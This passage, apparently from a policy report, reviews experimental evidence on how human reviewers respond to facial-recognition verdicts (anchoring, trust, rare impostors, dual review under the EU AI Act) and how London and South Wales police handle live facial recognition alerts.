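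### Deciding before the advice appears

A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict together with the faces may start from the verdict and look for reasons to agree, which psychologists call anchoring. Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, saw signs of it among people in Milwaukee using crime-mapping software. Police participants often accepted the first map they saw, while residents and technical experts were more inclined to change the settings and make new maps. Only seven of the 60 participants worked in law enforcement, and reading a crime map is very different from comparing two faces.

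One remedy is to delay the advice. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, reviewed research on AI-assisted decisions and classified the interaction patterns, which include giving advice at the outset, after the person's own judgement, or on request. They found that such simple patterns dominate the research, with little real exchange between person and machine.

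Kokje and colleagues tested delayed advice in face matching in three further pre-registered experiments, using an algorithm that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one, 80 people saw the algorithm's verdict automatically on half the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it on 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People asked when they were unsure, and then tended to follow the verdict whether it was right or wrong. When they did not ask, they avoided being misled by wrong verdicts but also missed right ones that would have corrected their own mistakes.

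In another experiment, 77 people saw the machine's verdict on every pair, but on half the pairs they had to ask for the similarity score. They asked on 20% of the pairs where the verdict was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, so their requests picked out errors slightly better than chance. But wrong verdicts were so rare that about 88% of the verdicts they queried were right. Participants followed the machine less often after asking for a score, and their accuracy fell on pairs where the verdict was right.

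In the most promising design, the 86 participants first recorded a judgement without help and saw the machine's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their answer. For comparison, they judged other pairs with the verdict on screen from the start. The published percentages correspond to the following errors per 1,000 pairs.

| Type of error | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
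|---|---|---|
| Person overruled a right verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Person accepted a wrong verdict they had seen | 21 | 9 |
| Person had already made the machine's error, so saw no verdict | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The machine alone would have made 75 errors, and the participants' first judgements contained about 117. People who decided before seeing the machine's verdict reached a final accuracy of 93.2%, slightly higher than the machine's. Their advantage over people who saw the verdict from the start was not statistically significant.

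The delay was meant to reduce automation bias, but its benefit in the table was that participants overruled fewer correct verdicts. They also missed more of the machine's errors, 28 against 21, because a person who independently made the same mistake as the machine never received a warning. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk settings such as passport control, where scepticism is valuable. The increase in missed errors gives that suggestion little support. An agency would also need to know how many of the missed errors were false matches.

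The result depends on the machine and the participants having similar accuracy. When participants disagreed with the machine and the machine was right, they kept their own wrong answer 41% of the time. If they did the same with a 99% accurate machine, the final accuracy would be only about 95%. Recording the reviewer's first judgement would still be useful to an agency because it shows whether the reviewer or the machine supplied the final answer.

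In an honours thesis, Hua (2023) also had people judge faces before seeing the verdict. The 56 participants became more accurate once they saw it, which shows that the advice helped, but the result does not show whether judging the faces first made any difference.

### Enforced reflection and forensic procedure

A stronger measure is to make people think before they can accept advice, for instance by imposing a wait. The evidence comes from other tasks. In a 2021 nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong advice under a group of such measures than when they saw explanations straight away. The researchers reported the measures together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Kokje and colleagues note that the explanations were also written reasons, which gave people more to think about than a similarity score does.

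Forensic scientists have developed a method called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order of information more completely. The examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene and notes its features before seeing the suspect's sample. Information that might sway the comparison comes later, if at all, and the examiner records any change of opinion. In a facial search, an operator would describe the probe image before opening the candidate list, then compare the faces before learning their scores and ranks.

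This procedure grew out of work on evidence such as fingerprints and DNA. The face experiments above tested only one part of it, the recorded first judgement. The full procedure would also take time, which an operator reviewing a serious crime may have but an officer responding to a live alert does not.

### Training and choosing reviewers

Better reviewers would improve any of these arrangements, but training may not produce them. Carragher and colleagues describe face-matching ability as rather resistant to training, although they cite one study that suggests otherwise. Forensic examiners do well after years of specialised work, but not everyone who checks a passport or an alert can get that experience.

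Professional experience may not protect people from wrong advice either. Ng compared face-matching professionals with novices who used the same kind of machine support. Both groups trusted the machine less and performed worse on the pairs where it gave wrong advice.

Training can also warn people about automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to include measures that help reviewers remain aware of this bias, but awareness alone may achieve little. Fysh and Bindemann told students that some labels would be wrong, and those students still missed more than half of the impostors labelled "same".

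Selecting reviewers looks more promising because individuals differ so much. In the 2024 experiment by Carragher and colleagues, 74 of the 160 participants equalled or beat the machine's 95% accuracy when they worked with it, and 15 made no mistakes. These 74 had averaged 86% without help, compared with 79% for the others.

Some of those who scored 95% or above were probably lucky. Each person judged only 40 pairs with the machine's help, so two errors brought a score down to 95%. If all 160 people had shared the group's average accuracy of 91.3%, about 31% of them would have scored 95% or above by chance, but 46% did. About four would have had perfect scores, but 15 did, which suggests that some people really were better. An agency would need a much longer test to identify them.

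An agency could not rely on applicants' ratings of their own ability, because participants' confidence had no significant correlation with their accuracy, whether they gave the rating before or after the task. The agency would also need to know more than how well applicants match faces unaided. Eight participants corrected both of the machine's errors but also overturned two of its correct verdicts, so they were exactly as accurate as the eight who accepted everything.

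### Why trust helps on average and hurts when the machine is wrong

Carragher and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to study trust. Before seeing any of the machine's verdicts in the main task, 130 participants said they trusted it to help and 30 said they did not. With the machine's help, accuracy rose by a median of 10 points among those who trusted it and 6.25 points among those who did not.

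The same trust lowered accuracy on the two pairs that the machine got wrong. The table shows how often each group judged such pairs correctly.

| Group | Without the machine | With its wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the machine | 78% | 53% |
| Did not trust it | 79% | 67% |

Both results follow if trust makes people more willing to accept the machine's verdicts, right or wrong, but no better at judging them. The machine gave 38 right verdicts for every two wrong ones, so a person who followed it more often gained many correct answers and lost few. At the rates in the table, people who trusted a 95% accurate machine would fail to correct about 24 of the 50 errors it made per 1,000 pairs, compared with 17 for people who did not trust it.

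Seven extra errors may be acceptable if reviewers who trust the machine leave a larger number of its correct verdicts unchanged. They are harder to accept if they are false matches that lead to arrests. Average accuracy could then improve while the machine's mistakes did more harm.

This is early evidence. The comparison on wrong verdicts was exploratory, only just reached statistical significance, and used two pairs per person and only 30 people who distrusted the machine. The researchers also did not change anyone's trust, so people who trusted the machine from the start may have differed in other ways. A campaign to raise trust among sceptical officers might therefore not produce the same gains. But trust did rise with use. By the end, 14 of the 30 who had not trusted the machine said it had helped them.

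### Adding a second reviewer

Because one reviewer may accept a wrong verdict, an agency can require two to agree. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires this for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition and searches for an unknown face in a database. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as those at a passport gate.

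The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove the requirement for the agencies most likely to use such systems. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments of 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027. It does not bind police or border officers in the United Kingdom.

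Requiring two reviewers to confirm each match reduces false matches but increases missed ones. If each reviewer accepts 90% of true matches and they decide independently, both will accept only 81%. This can be reasonable for an agency that considers false matches much worse than missed ones.

The number of false matches a second reviewer catches depends on what both reviewers have seen. The trusting participants in the 2024 experiment misjudged about 22.5% of the machine's error pairs when they worked without its verdict. If nothing else linked their mistakes, two such reviewers would both be wrong on about 5% of these pairs. With the wrong verdict on screen, participants were wrong 47% of the time. By the same calculation, two would both be wrong on about 22% of the pairs, four times as many, even if the second reviewer had not spoken to the first or seen their answer.

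The shared label makes both reviewers more likely to be wrong in the cases where the machine is wrong, which are the ones the second check is supposed to catch. Two signatures on an identification may then show little more than that two people accepted the machine's verdict. Even 22% is optimistic, because lookalikes who deceive one person tend to deceive another.

Article 14(5) requires the reviewers to work separately from each other, but it does not require either to work without the machine's output. An agency could go further by hiding the score and the first reviewer's answer from the second reviewer. In a database search, the second reviewer would still know that the software had selected the face, unless the agency mixed that face with other candidates.

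### Who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that a reviewer can protect the agency more than the public. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company presents itself as kinder to the environment than it is. The paper draws on Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, who wrote in 2022 that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Some protections in EU data protection law cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency also has a legal reason to give a person a nominal role in the decision.

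When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the decision, even though the agency chose the algorithm, set the threshold and decided how long each check should take. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A defender of human review can reply that this is an argument against nominal oversight, and that the remedy is to give reviewers a real role. Wilson and colleagues accept that well-designed combinations could draw on the strengths of both people and machines. They ask what the reviewer can see, when the reviewer can intervene and whether intervening has a meaningful effect. Article 14(5) likewise requires competence and authority as well as a check by a second person. Removing the reviewer would not by itself make the agency more accountable,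 and it would leave nobody to stop an obvious mistake.

The reply is sound in principle, but the agency must then show that its reviewers correct enough errors to make up for the correct verdicts they overturn. The reply also weakens the case for treating an accepted false match as one officer's personal failure. Where the display, the time allowed and the shared label make a mistake likely, the people who designed the review bear more of the responsibility. In the 2024 experiment, people who trusted the machine failed to correct nearly half of the errors they saw, even though they had no deadline and knew that it made errors.

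## What laboratory face-matching studies leave out

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people judging photographs on a screen or in a booklet. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* includes a typical test, with 90 pairs of photographs of male models. Half of the pairs show the same man twice. The researchers cropped each photograph to the face, printed the pairs in a booklet and set no time limit. People had to answer "same" or "different" for every pair. The table compares this kind of test with a reviewer's job.

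| Feature | Typical experiment | Review at work |
|---|---|---|
| Different-person pairs | Half of the pairs | Very few at a passport desk, nearly all the faces in a candidate list |
| Time | Unlimited | A queue, or a person walking away |
| Machine | Invented verdicts, or errors chosen by researchers | A real system with its own errors |
| Faces | Two clear, cropped photographs | A living person or a frame of footage |
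| Other information | None | Documents, behaviour, travel history, a colleague's opinion |
| Possible answers | "Same" or "different" | Also a question, a second opinion or no action |
| Cost of an error | None | An arrest, a missed flight, an impostor admitted |

Some of these differences make the experiment easier than the job and others make it harder, so an agency can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from the published accuracy.

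### Rare impostors

People miss more impostors when impostors are rare. In a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, which Mueller and colleagues summarise, people missed about 25% of different-person pairs when these made up half the test, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. This low-prevalence effect also appears when people search luggage X-rays for weapons.

The main cause seems to be a shift in the criterion. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) gave 91 students 140 pairs of faces each, of which 20%, 50% or 80% showed different people. Students answered "same" more readily when mismatched pairs were rarer, while their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. The effect grew in later experiments that used photographs taken at least six months or a year apart. This makes sense, because someone who has seen many honest people who no longer look like their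 photographs will tend to attribute any difference to age.

Experience does not seem to protect against the effect. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) ran an online experiment with 704 people, including about 270 who said they checked identity documents at work, such as bar staff, police officers and security guards. Participants compared a passport photograph with a video of someone turning their head. Both groups missed more impostors when impostors were rare, and rejected more genuine holders when they were rare.

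Experiments with equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs probably overstate how many impostors a passport officer would catch, because impostors are rare at the border and people tend to miss whichever kind of pair is rare. In a candidate list, almost every face belongs to a stranger, so the same effect should make an operator more likely to reject the right person.

Mueller and colleagues compared similarity scores with simple "match" or "mismatch" verdicts in a test where mismatches were rare. They assembled 160 pairs of photographs of men to reflect London's ethnic mix, and only 16 pairs showed different people. They told participants that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier ones. Participants first rated each pair without help, then saw the system's output, which was always correct, and rated the pair again. One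 group of 54 people saw the similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only the verdict.

Both groups improved with the machine's help, but the group shown only the verdict leaned towards answering "same" and so missed more impostors. This lean appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the ratings they gave before seeing the verdict, probably because they had come to expect a match after a run of "match" verdicts. Their confidence also rose as much on doubtful pairs as on clear ones, whereas people who saw the score adjusted their confidence less when the score was near the threshold.

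Mueller and colleagues conclude that reviewers should always see the score, but their third experiment complicates this. The 111 people in it judged the same pairs without a machine, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that in the unaided ratings of the group shown only the verdict. Much of the response bias may therefore come from the rarity of impostors, with the score reducing it. An experiment with an error-free system also can't test whether scores help people reject a wrong verdict, and in the experiment by Kokje and colleagues they did not.

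Real impostors are probably much rarer than one in ten. If they were one in 1,000, a participant would have to judge about 10,000 pairs to see ten of them, which would take some 15 hours at the usual five to six seconds per pair. Experimenters have therefore measured the effect only at higher impostor rates, and how much stronger it gets at lower rates is unknown.

### Working against the clock

Time pressure lowers people's accuracy, which could make a machine's help more valuable. Hua and colleagues showed each of 129 participants pairs of photographs, some for two seconds, some for five and some for ten. Participants answered, saw the answer from a machine that was 92.3% accurate, and then answered again without seeing the photographs again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first column of results was calculated from the published averages.

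| Viewing time | First answer | Final answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8 | 77.6 | 14.8 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5 | 79.3 | 13.8 |
| 10 seconds | 67.6 | 79.8 | 12.2 |

The machine helped most when people had the least time, and it halved the accuracy gap between the shortest and longest viewing times. Even so, people's final answers were at least 12 points less accurate than the machine's.

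Participants changed their answers about a fifth more often after two seconds than after ten (17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8%). Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the machine. But first answers were also wrong about 15% more often after two seconds, so participants disagreed with the machine more often. This could explain most of the difference, even if they were no more likely to accept the machine's answer when they disagreed with it.

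People followed the machine's wrong verdicts at every viewing time, but it is still uncertain whether hurrying made this worse. On pairs that the machine got wrong, its verdict cut accuracy by 44% of the starting figure after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The difference between these times was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each one.

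The time pressure was also unlike a passport officer's. The photographs disappeared, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. An officer can keep looking at the traveller but has a queue to clear. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, and suggest that a time limit for a whole batch of pairs would be closer to real work.

Fatigue has had less attention. Participants in these online experiments typically finished in about 22 minutes, while a shift lasts for hours. Hua and colleagues cite research in which people matched faces less accurately as a task went on or after poor sleep. In one of those studies (Alenezi and colleagues, 2015), neither enforced rest nor a change of desk kept accuracy from falling. Short experiments therefore probably overstate how accurately reviewers match faces unaided. Tired people may rely on the machine more,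 as hurried people might, but these studies did not test that.

### Invented errors and real ones

Many experimenters choose which of the algorithm's verdicts will be wrong. Some ignore which faces an algorithm would confuse, while others, including Hua and colleagues, reverse a real system's verdicts on the face pairs whose scores are nearest its threshold.

Whether a study uses a system's real errors or assigns errors at random affects how easily people catch them. If people and machines judged the same strangers to look alike, reviewers would catch fewer real errors than random ones. In the third experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people's similarity ratings correlated with the system's scores at 0.54 on same-person pairs. The correlation was 0.43 on different-person pairs, but there were only 16 of these and the result was not statistically significant. The overlap seems partial, so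 people will miss some of a machine's errors and find others obviously wrong. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a match between two people who appear to be of different sexes.

Reversing an algorithm's verdicts near its threshold is a reasonable way to simulate its errors, because most of the real algorithm errors that Kokje and colleagues used fell near the threshold. But the method leaves out confident false matches, which a search of millions of faces is likely to produce.

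Three experiments used real face-matching systems, but none tested reviewers on a current commercial system's rare errors while showing them its verdict, which is the situation that human review is meant to handle. Edakoth and colleagues used false matches from commercial algorithms but did not show people the verdict. Mueller and colleagues showed real verdicts, all of them correct. Kokje and colleagues showed real verdicts that included errors, but the verdicts came from a free algorithm that was right only about 93% of the time.

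### Living faces and poor images

A cropped photograph leaves out information that a living person provides, such as build, movement and the face from several angles. The evidence suggests that this extra information does not make matching much easier.

*Face morphing attacks* describes a study in which 47 students approached 1,410 people on a university campus, each holding up a passport-sized photograph and asking whether it showed the student. People were right 83.2% of the time when it did and 84.0% of the time when it showed someone else, which gives a d′ of about 1.96. Volunteers comparing photographs had a d′ of 1.81 on the easiest different-person pairs in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, and Carragher and Hancock's participants had a d′ of 1.67. The comparison is rough because the studies used different faces. The students' photographs were only a few weeks old, and the researchers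 had to choose most of the other faces from the same small group of students, so a real impostor might be harder to spot.

Earlier live studies found similar or lower accuracy. *Face morphing attacks* reports overall accuracy of 83.1% and 79.9% for two of them, and 67.4% for a 1997 study by Kemp and colleagues. In the 1997 study, described in *Who is the Usual Suspect?*, experienced supermarket cashiers compared customers with the photographs on their credit cards.

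The students also tried a form of fraud that ordinary matching tests omit. They showed a third of the people a morph, a computer-made blend of the student's own face and another person's, which could let two people share a passport. People accepted the morph 49% of the time. No one was given a machine's verdict, so the study doesn't show whether seeing someone in person makes it easier to resist a wrong one.

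Poor images lower accuracy further. In an experiment by Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (*Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*), people and software both did worse with pixelated faces, and averaging several images of the same person improved the results. Naser and colleagues tested their copy of the Italian police system with clear frontal faces, but the police usually search with a still that an operator has picked from camera footage. The participants probably did better than they would have with such stills.

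Obscured faces may also make people rely more on the machine. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants moved further towards the machine's advice when the people pictured wore surgical masks. If blurred footage has the same effect, reviewers will rely on the machine most for the images on which it is least reliable.

### Consequences, colleagues and feedback

Participants lose nothing by getting a pair wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest that officials who know the consequences of missing a false passport might be less inclined to answer "same". They point to a 2024 study in which Stabile and colleagues used rewards to imitate such pressures, but doubt that virtual tickets or small cash payments can reproduce the pressure of protecting national security. Higher stakes could also make officers more inclined to answer "same", for example if managers blame them for long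 queues. In either case, the stakes would most likely change the criterion (how readily officers answer "same") and may not make two faces easier to tell apart.

Reviewers also work with colleagues and supervisors, whom most experiments leave out. Howard et al. tested the effect of another person's opinion, but their volunteers never met that person, so the experiment could not measure the influence of a trusted partner or a senior officer.

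Document checkers rarely get feedback at work, so experiments without it are closer to ordinary work in this respect. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford and colleagues note that a checker might get feedback if the person produces another form of identification or if a supervisor runs a test. More feedback made the low-prevalence effect worse in their experiments. One likely reason is that it showed people how rarely impostors appeared.

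### Information beyond the face

An officer may notice that a traveller can't answer a simple question about their passport, or see a journey on the record that the traveller denies making. Such a clue can correct a mistaken impression of the face, provided that it is more common among impostors than among honest travellers. When clues are independent, they combine by multiplication:

odds after = odds before × weight of the face × weight of the other clue

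The weight of a clue is how many times as common it is among impostors as among honest travellers. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and a poor resemblance to the passport photograph has a weight of 20. A traveller who looks unlike their photograph has about a 2% chance of being an impostor. If they also fail a question, and failing it has a weight of 10, the chance rises to about 17%.

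If honest travellers fidget just as often as impostors, fidgeting has a weight of 1, and the chance that a fidgeting traveller is an impostor stays at 2%. An officer who gives fidgeting a weight of 10 will put that chance at 17%. If officers make this mistake with a nationality or an ethnic group, they will be too suspicious of its honest members every time. An officer can also count the same evidence twice, for instance by treating an alert on a traveller's record as confirmation of a match when the alert came from an earlier match by the same software.

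Tummon, Allen and Bindemann (2020), in *Body Language Influences on Facial Identification at Passport Control*, used virtual reality to test the effect of body language. Students in a virtual passport booth checked a queue of 100 animated travellers, six of them impostors. The researchers made some travellers more restless than others, but impostors were no more likely to be restless than the honest travellers chosen for comparison.

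Body language did not affect students who had no instructions about it. Those told to watch for it caught more of the restless impostors but also rejected more of the restless honest travellers. They treated movement as evidence of guilt. In one experiment, their criterion shifted towards rejecting travellers, from −0.40 for those who moved normally to 0.33 for the most restless, but their sensitivity (the ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones) did not change significantly.

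The animated travellers were much harder to match than real people, and each student saw only a few restless ones, so the effect may be a different size at an airport. Its direction is still a concern, because Tummon and colleagues cite research showing that police, customs and immigration officers also associate movement with deception. Documents can bias people in the opposite direction, since other studies the paper cites found that putting a photograph inside an identity document made people more likely to answer "same", so they missed more impostors.

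### Answers other than "same" and "different"

Most experiments require participants to give an answer for every pair of faces, even when they have no idea. An officer at work can ask the traveller a question, call a colleague or decide that a weak resemblance does not justify stopping anyone. Experiments that force an answer may therefore understate how well reviewers do at work.

Hua and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much this matters, because participants marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite. After seeing the machine's verdict, they still called 24% of their answers guesses, and 66% of these were right. If they had passed those pairs to someone else, their accuracy on the rest would have been 83%, compared with 79% on all pairs. The benefit to the agency would depend on how well the next person handled the pairs passed on.

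Referral also works only when people know they are unsure. About 13% of the definite answers were wrong, and an officer who felt equally certain would have had no reason to ask for help. Extra questions also delay honest travellers and keep innocent people stopped on the street for longer.

### What only a laboratory can show

In an experiment, researchers know for certain who is in every photograph, an advantage that no border or police record can match. An officer who admits someone on a borrowed passport will usually never find out, so an agency can count the impostors it caught but not those it missed.

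Laboratory studies allow controlled comparisons. Howard and colleagues showed the same pair of faces labelled "same" to some people and "different" to others, so the label was the only systematic difference between the groups. An agency would find it hard to justify giving officers false verdicts about real travellers. Tummon and colleagues note that field experiments are also difficult to organise and control, and that passport control is too sensitive for researchers to get access easily. Virtual reality offers a compromise between the laboratory and the field. *Facial Identification at a Virtual Reality Airport* (Tummon, Allen and Bindemann, 2019) found that matching animated travellers drew on similar mental processes to matching photographs.

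Several findings have held across different methods. People make many errors with strangers' faces in photographs and videos, in virtual airports and face to face. They move towards a machine's verdict whether researchers invent it or take it from a real algorithm, and whether they see it with the faces or after giving a first answer. With help from an accurate machine, people are usually more accurate than they were alone but less accurate than the machine. In most studies, people become more inclined to answer "same" when impostors are rare. However, the experiments with machine verdicts all used images, so the findings about human–machine teams have not yet been tested on faces seen in person.

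Other findings each rest on a single experimental setup. Machine advice helped people more under time pressure in one experiment, where the photographs disappeared from view. An earlier version with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effect was not significant. The evidence that scores work better than bare verdicts when impostors are rare is from a system that made no errors. The drop in detection at strict thresholds was measured on one collection of portraits, and the evidence that trusting the machine does harm when it is wrong is based on two wrong verdicts per person. New faces or a different task could change any of these results.

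## From a live alert to a street stop

When a live facial recognition camera flags someone, officers have to decide before the person walks away whether to stop them. They start with two images on a screen, much as in the experiments. Officers can then approach the person, ask questions and check records, which participants could not do in any experiment with machine verdicts.

### The path of one alert

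In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (April 2026) described how the Metropolitan Police (the Met) handles an alert. The table is based on their account.

| Stage | Who can stop the process | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| The force chooses a location and draws up a watchlist | The officer who authorises the deployment | A written application with the reasons for it |
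| The camera captures a face and the software scores it | Nobody | Nothing, because the system blurs faces that score too low |
| An alert appears on a screen | Specially trained engagement officers | The camera image and the watchlist image |
| Officers approach the person | The same officers | The living person and the surroundings |
| Officers check the person's identity | The officer asking the questions | Documents, answers and police records |
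| Officers release or arrest the person | The officer considering an arrest | All of the above |

An operator also watches the video to keep the system working and to support the engagement officers. A commander can halt the deployment at any time.

The system blurs the face of anyone who does not trigger an alert and deletes their facial data. This protects their privacy, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal called such instant deletion "crucial". The deletion also means that officers cannot recover a missed match.

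Longer watchlists give officers more false alerts to deal with. In tests that the Met commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 to someone on a list of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 when the list had 10,000.

Before approaching anyone, the engagement officers must consider whether something about the person, the equipment or the surroundings could have caused the alert. Under the Met's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop and is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, a search or detention. However, the policy sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to their assessment of the match and any risk.

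Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, went through an earlier version of this process in February 2024. Near London Bridge, the software matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson serious injury. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. According to the South West Londoner, they held him for 30 minutes. They let him go after checking police records about his brother and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone.

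Documents and records are better than faces for telling brothers apart, but officers usually see them only after stopping someone, so checking them can prevent a wrongful arrest but not a wrongful stop.

Thompson challenged the policy in force when officers stopped him, and later its replacement. He received a settlement over the original policy. The court found the new policy lawful, as the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports. The judges considered whether the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough. They did not assess how well officers catch false matches.

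### What observers saw in London

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, observed the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments, starting in June 2018. Researchers joined officers in the control rooms, spoke to the teams on the street, attended briefings and debriefings, and read the force's documents. The software produced 46 matches, of which 42 were suitable for analysis.

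| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers dismissed the alert | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was right | 8 |

The journalist Tony Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate because only eight of its 42 matches were correct. But 20 of those matches were counted as wrong although nobody had checked the person's identity. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 (64%) had been wrongly matched.

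The officers' review removed some errors. If all 16 dismissed alerts were false, officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts, not counting the four people they lost. If some of the 16 were correct, officers caught a smaller share of the false alerts and also let people on the watchlist go.

Fussey and Murray found that officers judged alerts inconsistently and worked with a "presumption to intervene", tending to stop the person unless they saw a reason not to. The experiments on labels suggest one explanation, since people need less resemblance to answer "same" when a machine has already labelled the faces that way. The setting may also have contributed, because an officer who hesitates can lose the person in the crowd, and a stop may seem a quick way to settle the doubt.

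Acting on most alerts can be reasonable. If the person on the watchlist is dangerous, an officer might justifiably make a stop with only a one-in-three chance of being right. But the Met had set up the deployments partly as a trial, and Fussey and Murray criticised it for mixing research with police operations. For example, a researcher would treat avoiding the cameras as declining to take part, but a police officer might find it suspicious.

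The Met saw a draft of the report and chose not to use its right of reply. After publication it attacked the findings, according to Tony Thompson's article.

### What observers saw in South Wales

*An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) studied live deployments from 2017 to 2018, starting with the Champions League final in Cardiff. The force replaced its algorithm during this period. The table uses the operators' own logbooks.

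| Algorithm | Alerts | Judged right | Judged wrong | Unknown | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,710 | 94 | 1,962 | 654 | 4 |
| Second | 146 | 38 | 72 | 36 | 14 |

These operators rejected most of the alerts, and with the first algorithm they judged only 3% to be right, so a tendency to act on alerts is not inevitable. Officers may be more likely to act on a wrong alert from a better system, because they have less reason to doubt an alert when most of the earlier ones were correct.

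Operators were more likely to accept alerts with higher similarity scores, and this link seemed to strengthen as the system improved. High-scoring matches were probably correct more often, but the scores may also have swayed the operators. The study can't separate these explanations because it counted a match as a false positive whenever the operators judged it wrong. If they rejected a correct match, it would be recorded as the machine's error.

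Davies and colleagues proposed the name "assisted facial recognition", because operators confirmed or rejected the software's suggestions. Fussey, Davies and Innes later drew on both trials to argue, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, that police discretion and the technology shape each other. South Wales Police responded more warmly than the Met had. The BBC's *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'* quotes Richard Lewis of the force as saying that the Cardiff report gave a "balanced perspective".

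### What the Met reports now

The software has improved since these trials. False alerts fell from 87.5% of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records cited by the South West Londoner.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarises the force's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. Cameras scanned more than three million faces, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. The system raised ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

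A stricter threshold may explain part of the recent fall in the false alert rate. According to Holgate and Farbey, the Met used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024, so POST's figure of 0.6 for 2024–25 appears to be out of date. The system raised a false alert for about one face in 33,000 over roughly the first eight months of 2024, and for about one in 300,000 in the year covered by the annual report. The higher threshold should also have made the system miss more people on the watchlist, but the Met can't count those misses from its alerts.

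Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If 30% were, the figure is about 0.2%. Even a real imbalance might come partly from the watchlist, since a list with many Black people on it gives Black passers-by more chances to resemble someone.

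A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. POST counted 2,067 true alerts in 2024–25, more than twice the number of arrests in the annual report. The campaign group Big Brother Watch told the BBC that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists also include people who must obey court-imposed conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

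### Fixed cameras in Croydon

The Met usually mounts its cameras on vans. From October 2025 to March 2026, it tested cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at two places on Croydon's high street. Staff monitored the video remotely and switched the cameras on only when officers were present. This frees up vans, but the person watching the screen can't see the passer-by in person.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the system raised one false alert, which led to a brief stop. An earlier Met release, *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*, reports that officers located wanted people in less than half the time it took with vans.

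The force also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because it does not show what happened in similar areas without them. Statewatch's *England* noted that the Met had not released the full evaluation. The force told Statewatch it would include information about the pilot in its next annual report, due around October 2026.

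A trial by London's rail police also produced one false match, after scanning more than 500,000 faces. But Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that it cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests. A low false alert rate therefore shows little about how useful a deployment is, since a system that never raised an alert would have a perfect rate.

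### What a false alert leaves out

A false alert occurs when the software wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on the watchlist. The count of false alerts leaves out people on the watchlist who walk past undetected. The government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) puts the chance of detecting someone on the list at 89%, based on the National Physical Laboratory's tests. If that rate held on the street, the Met's 2,067 true alerts would imply about 255 missed matches. The real number could well be higher, since the tests used the old threshold of 0.6.

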